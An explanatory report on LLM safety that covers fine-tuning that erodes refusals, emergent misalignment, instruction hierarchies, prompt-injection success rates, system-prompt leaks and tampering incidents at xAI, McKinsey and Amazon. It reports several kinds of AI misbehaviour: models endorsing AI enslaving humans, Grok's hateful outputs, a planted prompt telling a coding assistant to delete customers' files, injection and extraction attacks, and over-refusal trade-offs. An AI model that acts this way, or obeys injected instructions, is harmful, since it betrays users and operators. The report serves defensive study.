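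Not every study finds that fine-tuning makes models less safe. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four small models with LoRA, mostly on tasks with checkable answers, and tested them on 1,840 unsafe prompts. Harmfulness generally rose early in training and then fell. Both 8-billion-parameter models ended about where they had started, and Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful answers fell from 27.0% to 8.5% after mathematics training. Training on multiple-choice science questions led the same model to answer safety questions with single letters. The automated judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe, which inflated the model's harmfulness rate to 48.7%.

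Some reported losses of safety may therefore be measurement errors. Such errors can't explain most of Cao and colleagues' result, since they counted incoherent answers separately and their two judges agreed on whether the model had complied in 98.7% of LoRA answers. The training data probably explains more of the difference, as task-style datasets did little damage in their study too.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on two instruction collections, then repeated the fine-tuning on the same questions with answers the model had written itself. The version trained on its own answers lost far less safety. Here too, the data seems to matter, with unfamiliar answers weakening safety more than the act of training does.

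The pharmacy's accidental loss of refusals would be a systematic error, but causing the same loss on purpose would be tampering. Deliberate removal is faster and more thorough. In a test by Qi and colleagues, training on harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. Those examples remain in the dataset as evidence, while an investigator who read the pharmacy's training data would find only polite answers about cold remedies.

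### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can also change how a model responds to harmless requests. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model harmless questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. Some recommended violence, and others asserted that AI should enslave humans. The team calls this effect emergent misalignment. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

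The effect didn't appear after training on secure code, or after training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for flaws, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues conclude that the apparent intent behind the answers matters, as well as their content.

Broad misalignment is a different fault from failing to refuse harmful requests. The models trained on insecure code typically still refused openly harmful requests, while models trained to comply with such requests did not become broadly misaligned. A provider who retests only refusals could therefore approve a model that gives dangerous advice to someone who says they are bored.

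It is less clear how easily this could happen by accident. Most of the experiments use synthetic data that is bad throughout, and few customers would supply such data. Betley and colleagues cite one project that used incorrect answers written by people. Broad misalignment appeared there too, but it was strongly correlated with incoherence.

Researchers disagree about the cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect to a few directions in the model's internal activity that exist before fine-tuning. Blocking them throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it brittle and sensitive to minor properties of the data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) considers it an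 open question why such narrow data generalises so widely. The effect has appeared in too many models and datasets to dismiss, but a rate measured on selected questions is weak evidence of how often a customer would encounter it.

### Hosted fine-tuning and open weights

When a customer fine-tunes a model through a provider's service, the provider keeps the weights. It can inspect the data, test the finished model and refuse to deploy it, and its filters and account enforcement still apply. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) describes the usual data check, in which classifiers scan the dataset before training and the provider rejects it if they flag too much. This check doesn't stop harmless data from accidentally weakening safety training, because the classifiers find nothing to flag. Only testing the finished model, as Microsoft does, would reveal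 that loss.

Some evidence suggests that hosted safeguards work. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service on the same datasets that had made their open models more harmful, and it became less harmful than the original. The service logged a safety evaluation, but the researchers couldn't tell whether OpenAI had altered the training, filtered the answers or done something else.

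That service is now closing. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations new to self-serve fine-tuning lost access on May 7, 2026, and existing customers can't start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models. Some of the demand may move to open-weight models, where the original developer can't make these checks.

The developer of an open-weight model has to consider every version that other people might make from it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that current safeguards built into the weights typically fail under the range of changes a downstream user can make. Yet *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds no tampering tests in the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models. OpenAI did run such tests on its gpt-oss models and reported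 that even adversarially fine-tuned versions stayed below its thresholds for high capability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). That test measures what the model could do once its refusals are gone, which is more useful to know when nobody can guarantee that the refusals will last.

### Defences and their costs

A more ambitious kind of data screening looks for harmless examples that can weaken a model's refusals. In tests reported in *DataShield* (2026), Phi-3-medium gave harmful answers to 60.4% of requests on one benchmark after ordinary fine-tuning. An earlier screening method, SEAL, reduced this to 33.2% with almost no change in task performance. DataShield's own method also lowered harmful answers while keeping task performance close to that of standard fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues had less success with a simpler approach. When they selected the 100 examples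 that conflicted least with safety training, the rate of harmful answers was still 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. Screening reduces the damage but does not make a model safe, since even with SEAL, Phi-3-medium answered a third of harmful requests. It also requires extra computation and discards some training data.

Retesting a model after fine-tuning can catch a loss of safety whatever caused it, but the results are noisy. Fraser and colleagues trained one small model five times with identical data and settings, changing only the random seed, and at one stage its harmfulness ranged from 73% to 82%. In an example from *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), an AI agent reviewed a fine-tuning job that used 1,000 harmless examples. It found that 7.33% of answers were harmful after fine-tuning, up from 5.33% before, and rated the risk as minimal.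 A single run can't establish whether a gap that small is real. Results also depend on the choice of test. One of Vishnubhotla and colleagues' models looked safer than the original on one set of questions and less safe on another. Reliable retesting therefore needs several runs and several benchmarks, which adds to its cost.

If a retest does find a loss, a few safety examples can be enough to repair it. Guo and colleagues brought harmful answers back to zero with ten safety examples after training on 100 harmless examples, and with 50 safety examples after training on 5,000 harmless ones. The models mostly kept their other abilities, though one lost 10.6 points on a reading test. Such repairs are worth checking for durability, because in *An Emergent Mirage* a similarly quick recovery from emergent misalignment turned out to depend largely on the lengths of the training answers.

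The provider can also restrict the training itself. Qi and colleagues designed a method that protects the opening of an answer by multiplying each token's influence on training by this weight:

w = 2 / (1 + (π / π₀)^β)

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives the token, π₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β sets how strongly the method limits change. At the start the two probabilities are equal and w is 1. For the second to fifth tokens, β is 2, and w falls to about 0.02 once a token has become ten times as likely. For later tokens, β is 0.1, and the same increase leaves w at 0.89. Training therefore soon nearly stops changing the probabilities of the opening tokens but continues to change those of the rest of the answer.

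When Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained to summarise dialogues, the method reduced harmful answers from 23.4% to 3.2% and lowered summary quality by 1.6 points. The trade-off was worse for mathematics, where ordinary training had left only 3.3% harmful answers. The method reduced that to 2.0% and lowered accuracy by 4.3 points.

SafeLoRA, another method, adjusts the weights after fine-tuning to bring them closer to those of the safety-trained model. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' tests, it made Llama models safer but generally less accurate, with accuracy falling about nine points in the worst science result. On the same science data, it made Qwen3-8B less accurate and more harmful.

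Developers can instead try to make the original safety training deeper. Qi and colleagues added 256 examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. The model then recovered from most harmful openings, though its win rate on a general test fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. It also kept more of its refusals after harmless fine-tuning, but harmful fine-tuning could still remove them. Preference training does not have to produce shallow safety. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a staged form of DPO that suppresses unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard DPO, including well past the opening.

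Anyone can keep training an open-weight model, so its defences have to withstand further training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that the best methods for making a model resist relearning dangerous abilities hold for only several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues' harmless runs took 200 steps. The Consensus also proposes curating the training data so that the model never acquires those abilities. This protection could remain even if fine-tuning removed all of the model's refusals, but the developer has to curate the data before training the model, and doing so may remove knowledge that legitimate users need.

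## How models rank system prompts, user messages and outside text

Operators rely on training to determine whose instructions a model follows when they conflict, as well as what it refuses. Suppose the pharmacy chain's system prompt restricts the chatbot to medicines. A customer asks it for help with a tax return, and a web page it has fetched contains a hidden instruction to recommend a particular brand. The chain wants the chatbot to help the customer only with medicines, and to read the page without following the hidden instruction.

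### Role markers in a single sequence

The model receives a single stream of text, in which special tokens mark where each part begins and which role it has, such as system, user or tool (the role for anything returned by a search or another program). These markers are themselves part of the input, and they carry authority only because training has taught the model to treat the text that follows them differently. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that ordinary chat logs teach some of this ranking even without special training, which makes correct role labels a security requirement.

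A marker records which channel text came through, not who wrote it. If a customer copies a stranger's email into the chat, the stranger's words arrive under the customer's marker. Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists pasted text in user messages as one area where the model behaves differently from its predecessor.

Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. Many websites keep their records in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection attack, somebody types text into a web form and the database runs part of it as a command. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the database a command with gaps in it and supply the visitor's text separately, so the database can only treat that text as data. These attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare, according to David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL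 injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025.

David C, a technical director at the centre, thinks the comparison with SQL injection misleads developers, because a language model has no boundary between commands and data that a similar fix could enforce. It only predicts the next token from the text so far. In a recruiter's system that scores CVs, for example, a candidate can hide an instruction to approve the application. Developers can train the model to rank instructions, mark the CV as data or try to detect the attack, but each of these adds a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make. David C concludes that, unlike SQL injection, prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

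Like the GAO's statement on immunity, this argument rules out a guarantee, but not a low failure rate.

### The instruction hierarchy

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed teaching models an explicit order of authority. They compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. Their hierarchy puts system messages at the top, user messages below them and tool outputs at the bottom.

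A lower-ranked instruction can be aligned or misaligned with those above it. A request for the pharmacy chatbot to answer in Spanish is aligned, and the chatbot should follow it. An attempt to talk the chatbot out of its role is misaligned. A question about fluid dynamics is also misaligned, though less obviously. The model should ignore a misaligned instruction if it can continue without it, and otherwise refuse.

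To make aligned training examples, the team split requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces and placed the pieces at different levels. They then trained the model to respond as it would to the whole request. For misaligned examples, they trained it to answer as if it had not seen the lower-ranked instruction. A separate model, rewarded for confusing the original one, wrote instructions to hide in search results. The team treated every instruction on a web page as misaligned.

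Wallace and colleagues report that this training improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's protection of its system prompt by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, although the new examples included no jailbreaks. The model also began to ignore or refuse some harmless requests. Some conflict between security and usefulness is unavoidable, since a model that never followed lower-ranked instructions would resist injection but be of little use to customers.

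OpenAI has since added a level. *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the order as system, developer, user, tool, and refers readers to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models. The system level is OpenAI's own, so the pharmacy chain's standing instructions would sit at the developer level. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, gives the most trust to Anthropic, then operators, then users. The order isn't strict, because users keep some protections that operators cannot remove. Under the constitution, Claude should treat instructions in documents and search results as information, not commands.

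Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give OpenAI's rule in mathematical form. Let B₀ be the set of all possible answers, and let Cᵢ be the set of answers that satisfy the instructions at level i. Working down from the top:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if the two sets have any answer in common

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, if they have none

The chain's instructions limit the model to answers about medicines. If a user asks for Spanish, the model can follow both instructions by answering about medicines in Spanish. If the user then demands tax advice, no answer can satisfy both that demand and the chain's instructions, so the model ignores the demand and keeps following the earlier instructions. If two instructions at the same level conflict, the model follows the later one.

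This rule is harder to teach through reinforcement learning than to write down. A model may rank the instructions correctly but still break the higher-ranked one because it lacks the skill to follow it. If a second language model judges the answers, the model being trained may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. A model can also score well on protecting secrets by refusing every question that mentions a password.

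Guo and colleagues at OpenAI used simple instructions that a short program can check, such as answering only yes or no. During training, an attacker model without safety guardrails writes a lower-ranked message, tries it on the current version of the model being trained, and uses the result to revise it, within a fixed budget. The model being trained is rewarded if its answer still follows the higher-ranked instruction. The attacks get harder to resist as training continues, because the attacker has to beat an improving model.

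Some tasks instead penalise excessive caution by presenting harmless requests written to look forbidden and counting a refusal as failure. When the researchers left these tasks out, average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the model's helpfulness score on safety-sensitive conversations fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

Other groups are changing the training examples or the number of levels in the hierarchy. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a method that handles five levels and treats violations near the top as more severe. Earlier published methods handled no more than three or four. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) builds preference pairs from two text-processing instructions. A program carries out each instruction to produce the two answers in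 a pair.

### How often models keep to the system prompt

A model can break its system prompt even when no one is trying to make it. It might overlook a formatting rule, or a tutoring bot might give away an answer because a pupil asked politely. The more rules a prompt contains, the more likely the model is to break at least one. If a model followed each rule in 98% of its answers, and lapses were independent, it would follow every rule in about 89% of answers with six rules and about 67% with twenty.

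Some prompts now contain far more than twenty rules. In November 2026 a well-known jailbreaker posted what appeared to be the full system prompt and tool definitions for Claude Fable 5.2. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026) that the file ran to 953,659 characters, about 196,000 of them on core behaviour, memory and safety. The prompt that leaked when Fable 5 came out five months earlier had about 120,000 characters in all.

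Published tests cover much smaller sets of rules. Some IH-Challenge tasks combine two to six rules, and GPT-5-Mini's reward levelled off at a high value on these, as it did on single rules. A model can therefore follow a handful of simple rules when trained on them, but this result doesn't show that it could follow hundreds.

The table shows how often GPT-5-Mini passed several other tests before and after the training. In every row but the last, passing means following the higher-ranked instruction. The tests in the first three rows use conversations of several turns, and the results are not broken down by conversation length.

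| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| System message against user | 84% | 95% |
| Developer message against user | 83% | 95% |
| System message against developer message | 86% | 86% |
| Maths tutor told by the developer to withhold the answer | 97% | 99% |
| Attacks from an online game, developer against user | 76% | 91% |
| Harmless requests that look forbidden | 79% | 100% |

The tutor test resembles a conversation in which a user objects to a rule and keeps pressing, and even the original model held out in nearly every case. The last row measures the opposite mistake, in which a model enforces a rule that doesn't apply. The original model failed 21% of the time, but it would fail much less often in ordinary use, because an attacker model had rewritten the test requests to look forbidden. The model's perfect score after training is less impressive than it looks, because the training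 included similar tasks. On a different over-refusal test, its score fell from 91% to 90%.

Models got no better at handling conflicts between system and developer messages, which matters if an operator tries to override the provider's rules. The hierarchy also can't protect a product from someone who rewrites the system prompt, since a better-trained model will follow the altered text more faithfully.

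The training made GPT-5-Mini's answers somewhat worse. In comparisons with OpenAI's older o1 model, the share of chats in which GPT-5-Mini gave the better answer fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

Guo and colleagues recruited 127 remote workers in the United States to attack the models and let them refine each attack after it failed. For most combinations of model and task, the successful attackers shared a bounty of $510. The workers defeated GPT-5-Mini on 36.2% of tasks, averaging 33 attempts per task, although only 1.5% of attempts worked. Against the trained version, they averaged 52 attempts per task and succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, or 0.4% of attempts. Adding a monitor, which uses the same model to check each answer for violations, reduced the success rates to 7.1% of tasks and 0.2% of attempts.

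The 0.4% figure is more relevant to a customer who asks one awkward question, though it probably overstates the risk because the customer isn't working for a bounty. The 11.7% figure is more relevant to someone who spends an afternoon on an attack, and it may rise with effort. When the researchers trained an attacker model against a fixed copy of the improved model, the attacker's success rate started low and climbed steadily, though the monitor slowed the increase.

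Operators can also use simpler measures, such as repeating their instructions after the user's message or having a second model rewrite the answer to fit the rules. Both made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust, with a small loss of ability. In the trained version, measures of this type added little robustness and caused a larger loss of ability, and some reduced both robustness and ability.

A system prompt can still make a model safer if the model has been trained to follow it. With safety rules in the prompt, unsafe behaviour on OpenAI's set of difficult conversations fell from 6.6% in GPT-5-Mini to 0.7% in the trained version. In July 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the Claude app's system prompt than without a system prompt, in both single questions and longer conversations. It reported the same of Claude Mythos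 5.1 in September.

### Current rates of prompt injection

Prompt injection attacks come through the lowest level of the hierarchy, which is text from third parties. They are most dangerous in agents, models that use software tools to browse, write code or send messages. Developers publish the results of their prompt injection tests in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model.

Attackers' success against Claude Opus 4.6 depended heavily on the setting, according to VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's February 2026 system card for the model. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a computer through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

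If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, ten attempts would have reached 86%. The actual rise was slower, which suggests that nearly all attempts failed in some scenarios, while early attempts succeeded in others. Averaging over scenarios hides this difference, which matters to an operator whose product resembles one of the more vulnerable scenarios.

Anthropic's results improved considerably over the next few months. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that browser agents using Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July, resisted every attack in 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up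 to about 2.3%. Real attackers also don't choose attacks at random, and they can study the model first.

Newer models have roughly kept or extended these gains. On September 1, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection, the kind that comes through documents and web pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, reports tests run without the additional safeguards the company uses in production. On every prompt injection test in the card, the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better. But it was more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances, and it refused malicious requests in agent tests least often of the models compared. A model can improve at resisting a stranger's hidden instructions without improving at refusing a user's open requests.

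Cheaper models, which companies use for large volumes of repetitive work, are also getting better at ignoring hidden commands. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a marked improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October.

After OpenAI trained a research version of GPT-5-Mini on IH-Challenge, the model's resistance to an internal collection of injection attacks rose from 44% to 100%, without any change to the system message. On CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark, its resistance rose only from 88% to 91%.

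OpenAI's 100% and Anthropic's 98% on the Gray Swan test come from different kinds of test, so they don't show that OpenAI's model is safer. OpenAI used a fixed collection of attacks, while the Gray Swan test gives the attacker 15 attempts. A fixed collection also becomes easier over time, because the attacks don't adapt and developers can train against the methods in it. Tests also define success differently. OpenAI's internal attacks are meant to make an agent take harmful actions such as sending malicious emails, whereas CyberSecEval 2 also includes plain conflicts between instructions. Some figures describe a model alone, while others describe a model with its production safeguards.

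The variation within one company's results is larger than most differences between companies. Opus 4.6's results ranged from 0% to 78.6% in a single system card. An external benchmark allows a fairer comparison if it gives every model the same attacks and number of attempts. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 had the best result on one such benchmark, run by Gray Swan.

Comparisons over time are more reliable when the developer and the test stay the same, and by that standard the fall from 5.5% to 2.0% is real progress. It doesn't refute the NCSC's warning, because an attacker who plants text on pages that thousands of agents will read can still succeed against some of them even if 98% of attempts fail.

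### Confidential prompts

Many operators instruct the model never to reveal its system prompt. Wallace and colleagues write that these operators may be trying to protect business logic, safety rules and sometimes passwords, and that a leaked prompt can help an attacker plan other attacks. Under the hierarchy, a request for the full text is misaligned, but the model should still answer basic questions about itself, such as whether it can browse the web.

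This protection is weak because the model must have access to the system prompt to follow it, and only the model's learned ranking prevents it from repeating or paraphrasing that text. GPT-5-Mini already protected a password in 98% to 99% of the prompts from one password-guessing game. That would be a good result for most rules, but after a secret leaks once, anyone can copy it.

The Fable 5.2 leak came just over two hours after the model's release, according to 凤凰网. Anthropic had published a 31,881-character system prompt the same day, about 3% as long as the leaked file. The comparison exaggerates how much the company withheld, since roughly 330,000 characters of the leaked file describe 128 software tools. 凤凰网 also attributes the leak to an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, whereas the published prompt covers chats in the Claude apps.

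Operators can limit the harm from a leaked system prompt by writing it as if customers will read it. If a pharmacy's chatbot needs a password to check stock, the surrounding software can store the password and make the request itself. The model then receives only the stock level, so users can't extract the password from it.

### Limiting permissions

Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that is tricked into acting for someone with fewer privileges than it has. They can usually fix such a program, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit what those attacks can achieve.

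Suppose the pharmacy chatbot can open customers' prescription records, send emails and read web pages. In the worst case, a successful injection lets whoever wrote a web page use the other two tools directly. The chatbot could then email a customer's prescriptions to someone who never had access to the records.

David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, a model's privileges drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. The pharmacy chatbot would lose access to the records and to email once it opened an outside web page. Ordinary software enforces the limit, so no wording on the page can change it. A system prompt instruction not to send records to strangers is weaker, because it relies on the ranking that the attack has defeated.

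The leaked Fable 5.2 prompt reportedly tells the model to refuse share trades and money transfers even when the user authorises them. A model with a payment tool can still make a payment if it disobeys this rule, but it can't if the operator removes the tool, regardless of what the model has read.

Strict permissions make agents less useful, since people buy them to combine private information with outside information and act on both. A chatbot that loses its email tool whenever it reads a web page can't send a customer a summary of that page unless a person or another program takes over. Operators may instead leave an agent's permissions broad and filter incoming text. David C warns against relying on lists of known attack phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Clearly marking outside text as data makes attacks harder but leaves some risk, and David C advises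 operators to consider not using a language model in systems that can't tolerate that risk.

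## System prompts altered by people with access

A model that has learned to rank its system prompt above other text will follow that prompt no matter who wrote it. The pharmacy employee's line about the house brand would precede every customer's question until somebody removed it. Adding the line takes no training data, computing power or knowledge of machine learning.

Tests of the model won't reveal the edit, because the weights haven't changed. If the provider reran its safety and ability tests, the scores would be the same. They would still describe the model accurately, but not the pharmacy's chatbot, which combines the model with a prompt the provider never tested.

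Changing a model's behaviour by altering its internals takes much more work than editing its system prompt. In 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude whose responses kept returning to the Golden Gate Bridge. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the company first had to find the parts of the model that represented the bridge and then amplify them. Two computer scientists told the news site 404 Media that editing the system prompt is how you would change a bot's output very quickly, with no regard for the effect on the rest of the system.

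The same speed makes prompts useful for repairs. The writer Drew Breunig reviewed a 17,000-word system prompt for Claude and found many "hotfixes", short additions that deal with problems discovered after release. One told Claude that Donald Trump was president, a fact more recent than its training data. Companies make such edits constantly, so a harmful one can look routine.

### Grok's three failures in 2025

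Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, also answers publicly on the social network X, where users can call it into any discussion. Its system prompt caused three public failures between February and July 2025, and most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from xAI.

In February 2025, an xAI employee added an instruction to Grok's system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation, and Grok stopped using them. X users found the instruction by reading the prompt, which xAI had left visible to them. In *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, Nolan (2025) reports that co-founder Igor Babuschkin said the employee thought the change would help and made it without asking anyone for confirmation. Babuschkin said the company reverted it as soon as people pointed it out. Neither he nor the press said exactly how long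 the instruction was in place, but The Decoder (2025) reported both the discovery and the reversal on February 23.

If Babuschkin's account is right, the employee meant well. The edit was still tampering, because it was deliberate and worked against xAI's advertised purpose for Grok, to be "maximally truth-seeking". Babuschkin also said that Musk was not involved, but outsiders cannot verify this.

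The May failure was much more conspicuous. Users who asked Grok about a baseball player's salary or the name changes of the streaming service HBO received remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that courts and journalists have widely disputed. Users posted examples, and CNBC reproduced the behaviour, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The behaviour stopped within a few hours, and many of the replies were deleted.

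xAI explained itself late the next day, in a statement that VentureBeat published in full. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, somebody had made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the Grok bot on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, and that person had got round it. The company promised to publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to add checks so that employees could not edit a prompt without review, and to set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. It did not say who made the change, what the new text was or how it had escaped review.

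This is the clearest case of tampering of the three, although the motive is unknown. Grok told one user that a "rogue employee" was to blame and gave another the supposed wording of the edit. Neither answer is good evidence, because a chatbot can repeat text from its prompt or a news report but can also invent an explanation, and users can't tell which it has done.

In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to other code that feeds the bot brought outdated instructions back into use at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. xAI says it noticed the bad responses the next morning. The update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot.

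To find the cause, xAI's staff ran experiments that included removing parts of the instructions to see how the answers changed. They traced the behaviour to three lines that encouraged Grok to be blunt about political correctness, match the tone of the post it was answering, and be engaging, as a human would. Matching the tone of a hateful discussion led Grok to add more hate. xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

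On xAI's account, the July failure was a systematic error, since nobody meant to restore the old instructions and they affected answers for as long as they were active. But the error also helped people who wanted Grok to misbehave. Musk said that the bot had been "too compliant to user prompts", which anyone who wrote an extremist post could exploit. Some of the worst answers may therefore have come from deliberate evasion.

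### Whether xAI kept publishing its prompts

In May 2025, xAI said the public would be able to review every change it made to Grok's prompts. But Simon Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about political correctness, which xAI blamed for the July failure, did not appear in the history of its published prompts. xAI copied prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison recommended updating the public copy automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

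The public copy of Grok's system prompt differed from the one Grok received, but that doesn't necessarily mean xAI concealed anything. If old instructions returned through a code update, perhaps nobody edited a prompt file, and so nobody thought to publish one.

xAI continued to publish its system prompts for a while. In mid-July, users found that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, sometimes searched for what Musk had said on the subject. xAI added a line to the prompt requiring independent analysis, and Willison (2025) found the change on GitHub.

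By the end of May 2026, however, the repository had not been updated for about six months, according to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page on a site that tracks public code. Either xAI had left these prompts unchanged for half a year, which would be unusual for a chatbot under active development, or it had changed them without publishing the changes. In July 2026 the company released the code of its programming tool, Grok Build, including the main system prompt. But Willison (2026) found a single upload with no earlier versions, so readers could see the prompt as it was then but not how it had changed. xAI still publishes some prompts, but it seems to have stopped keeping its May 2025 promise.

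### McKinsey's Lilli

An outsider can also gain the ability to edit a company's prompts. The consulting firm McKinsey built an internal chatbot, Lilli, for its staff of more than 43,000. McKinsey says that 72% of the firm uses Lilli and that it handles more than 500,000 requests a month.

On March 9, 2026, a security startup called CodeWall announced that its AI agent had broken into the database behind Lilli, McKinsey's AI platform. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that the agent started without a password and gained full read and write access within two hours. It says the agent could reach 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files, 57,000 user accounts and 95 configurations for 12 types of model. The same database held Lilli's system prompts, and CodeWall says an attacker could have rewritten them to distort financial advice, leak confidential information or remove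 safety instructions.

CodeWall's 95 configurations include model settings as well as prompts, and it does not say how many were prompts, so reports of "95 writable system prompts" claim more than CodeWall did. It says an attacker "could have" rewritten the prompts but does not report changing any, and it describes its testing as limited to verification. Its claim about altered prompts is therefore an inference from the access it says it had.

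McKinsey (2026) confirmed a vulnerability and said it was fixed within hours. Its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information. The statement does not mention prompts or employees' data. The two accounts are compatible if the agent could reach client records but never opened them. CodeWall says it saw live data, including an employee's identifier, but that isn't client information.

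In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, Kiledjian (2026) considers the vulnerability credible but much of the claimed scope unproven. CodeWall published no screenshots or other evidence of what its agent could do at each stage. Kiledjian argues that CodeWall does not clearly distinguish between data the agent could have reached, data it opened and data it copied. He also rejects CodeWall's claim that a modified prompt leaves no trace, because a well-run company may log changes to its database and keep earlier versions of its settings. He questions whether McKinsey's policy for reporting vulnerabilities gave CodeWall permission to explore a live database.

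The account also served as advertising. CodeWall sells automated security testing, and The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* describes the episode as a calling card. In *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, D'Angelo, another commentator from a company that sells AI security tools, calls the breach an ordinary software failure that happened to reach an AI system. The flaw allowed SQL injection, so the attack went through the software around the model and did not require tricking the model itself.

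There is good evidence that Lilli had a serious flaw, but no public evidence that anyone used it to alter a prompt. At Lilli's average rate of use, a corrupted prompt that stayed in place for 16 hours, as long as Grok's July fault lasted, would have shaped about 11,000 answers. If the change had been subtle, consultants would have had little reason to distrust those answers.

### Amazon's coding assistant

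In July 2025, an intruder changed the software that customers received for Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant that programmers can add to the code editor Visual Studio Code. *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a notice from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, explains that a digital key used to build the software had more permissions than it should have. The intruder used the key to add malicious code to the public repository, and Amazon's systems automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

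The planted code contained a prompt intended to make an AI assistant delete customers' files and cloud resources, according to Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025). Its effect would have been similar to that of editing Amazon's own system prompt, because the company's software would have delivered the intruder's instructions to the assistant. AWS says the code changed nothing in customers' systems because a syntax error kept it from running. The company revoked the key, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. It also withdrew version 1.84.0 and told customers to delete any copies.

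AWS's first public notice, a copy of which is preserved in thenote.app's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), said that researchers had reported an "attempted" modification. Two days later, the revised notice acknowledged that customers had received the malicious code. Both versions said that the code had harmed nobody, but the intruder's mistake was the reason, since the code had already passed through Amazon's release process.

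### The provider's own access

A provider can change its model's behaviour without breaking in or evading a review. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a restriction on requests about building advanced AI. This restriction deliberately weakened answers without telling users, although users were told when the model's cybersecurity and biology limits applied. According to the model's system card, as quoted in *Behold Mythos!*, the methods included modifying the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity and fine-tuning a small part of it.

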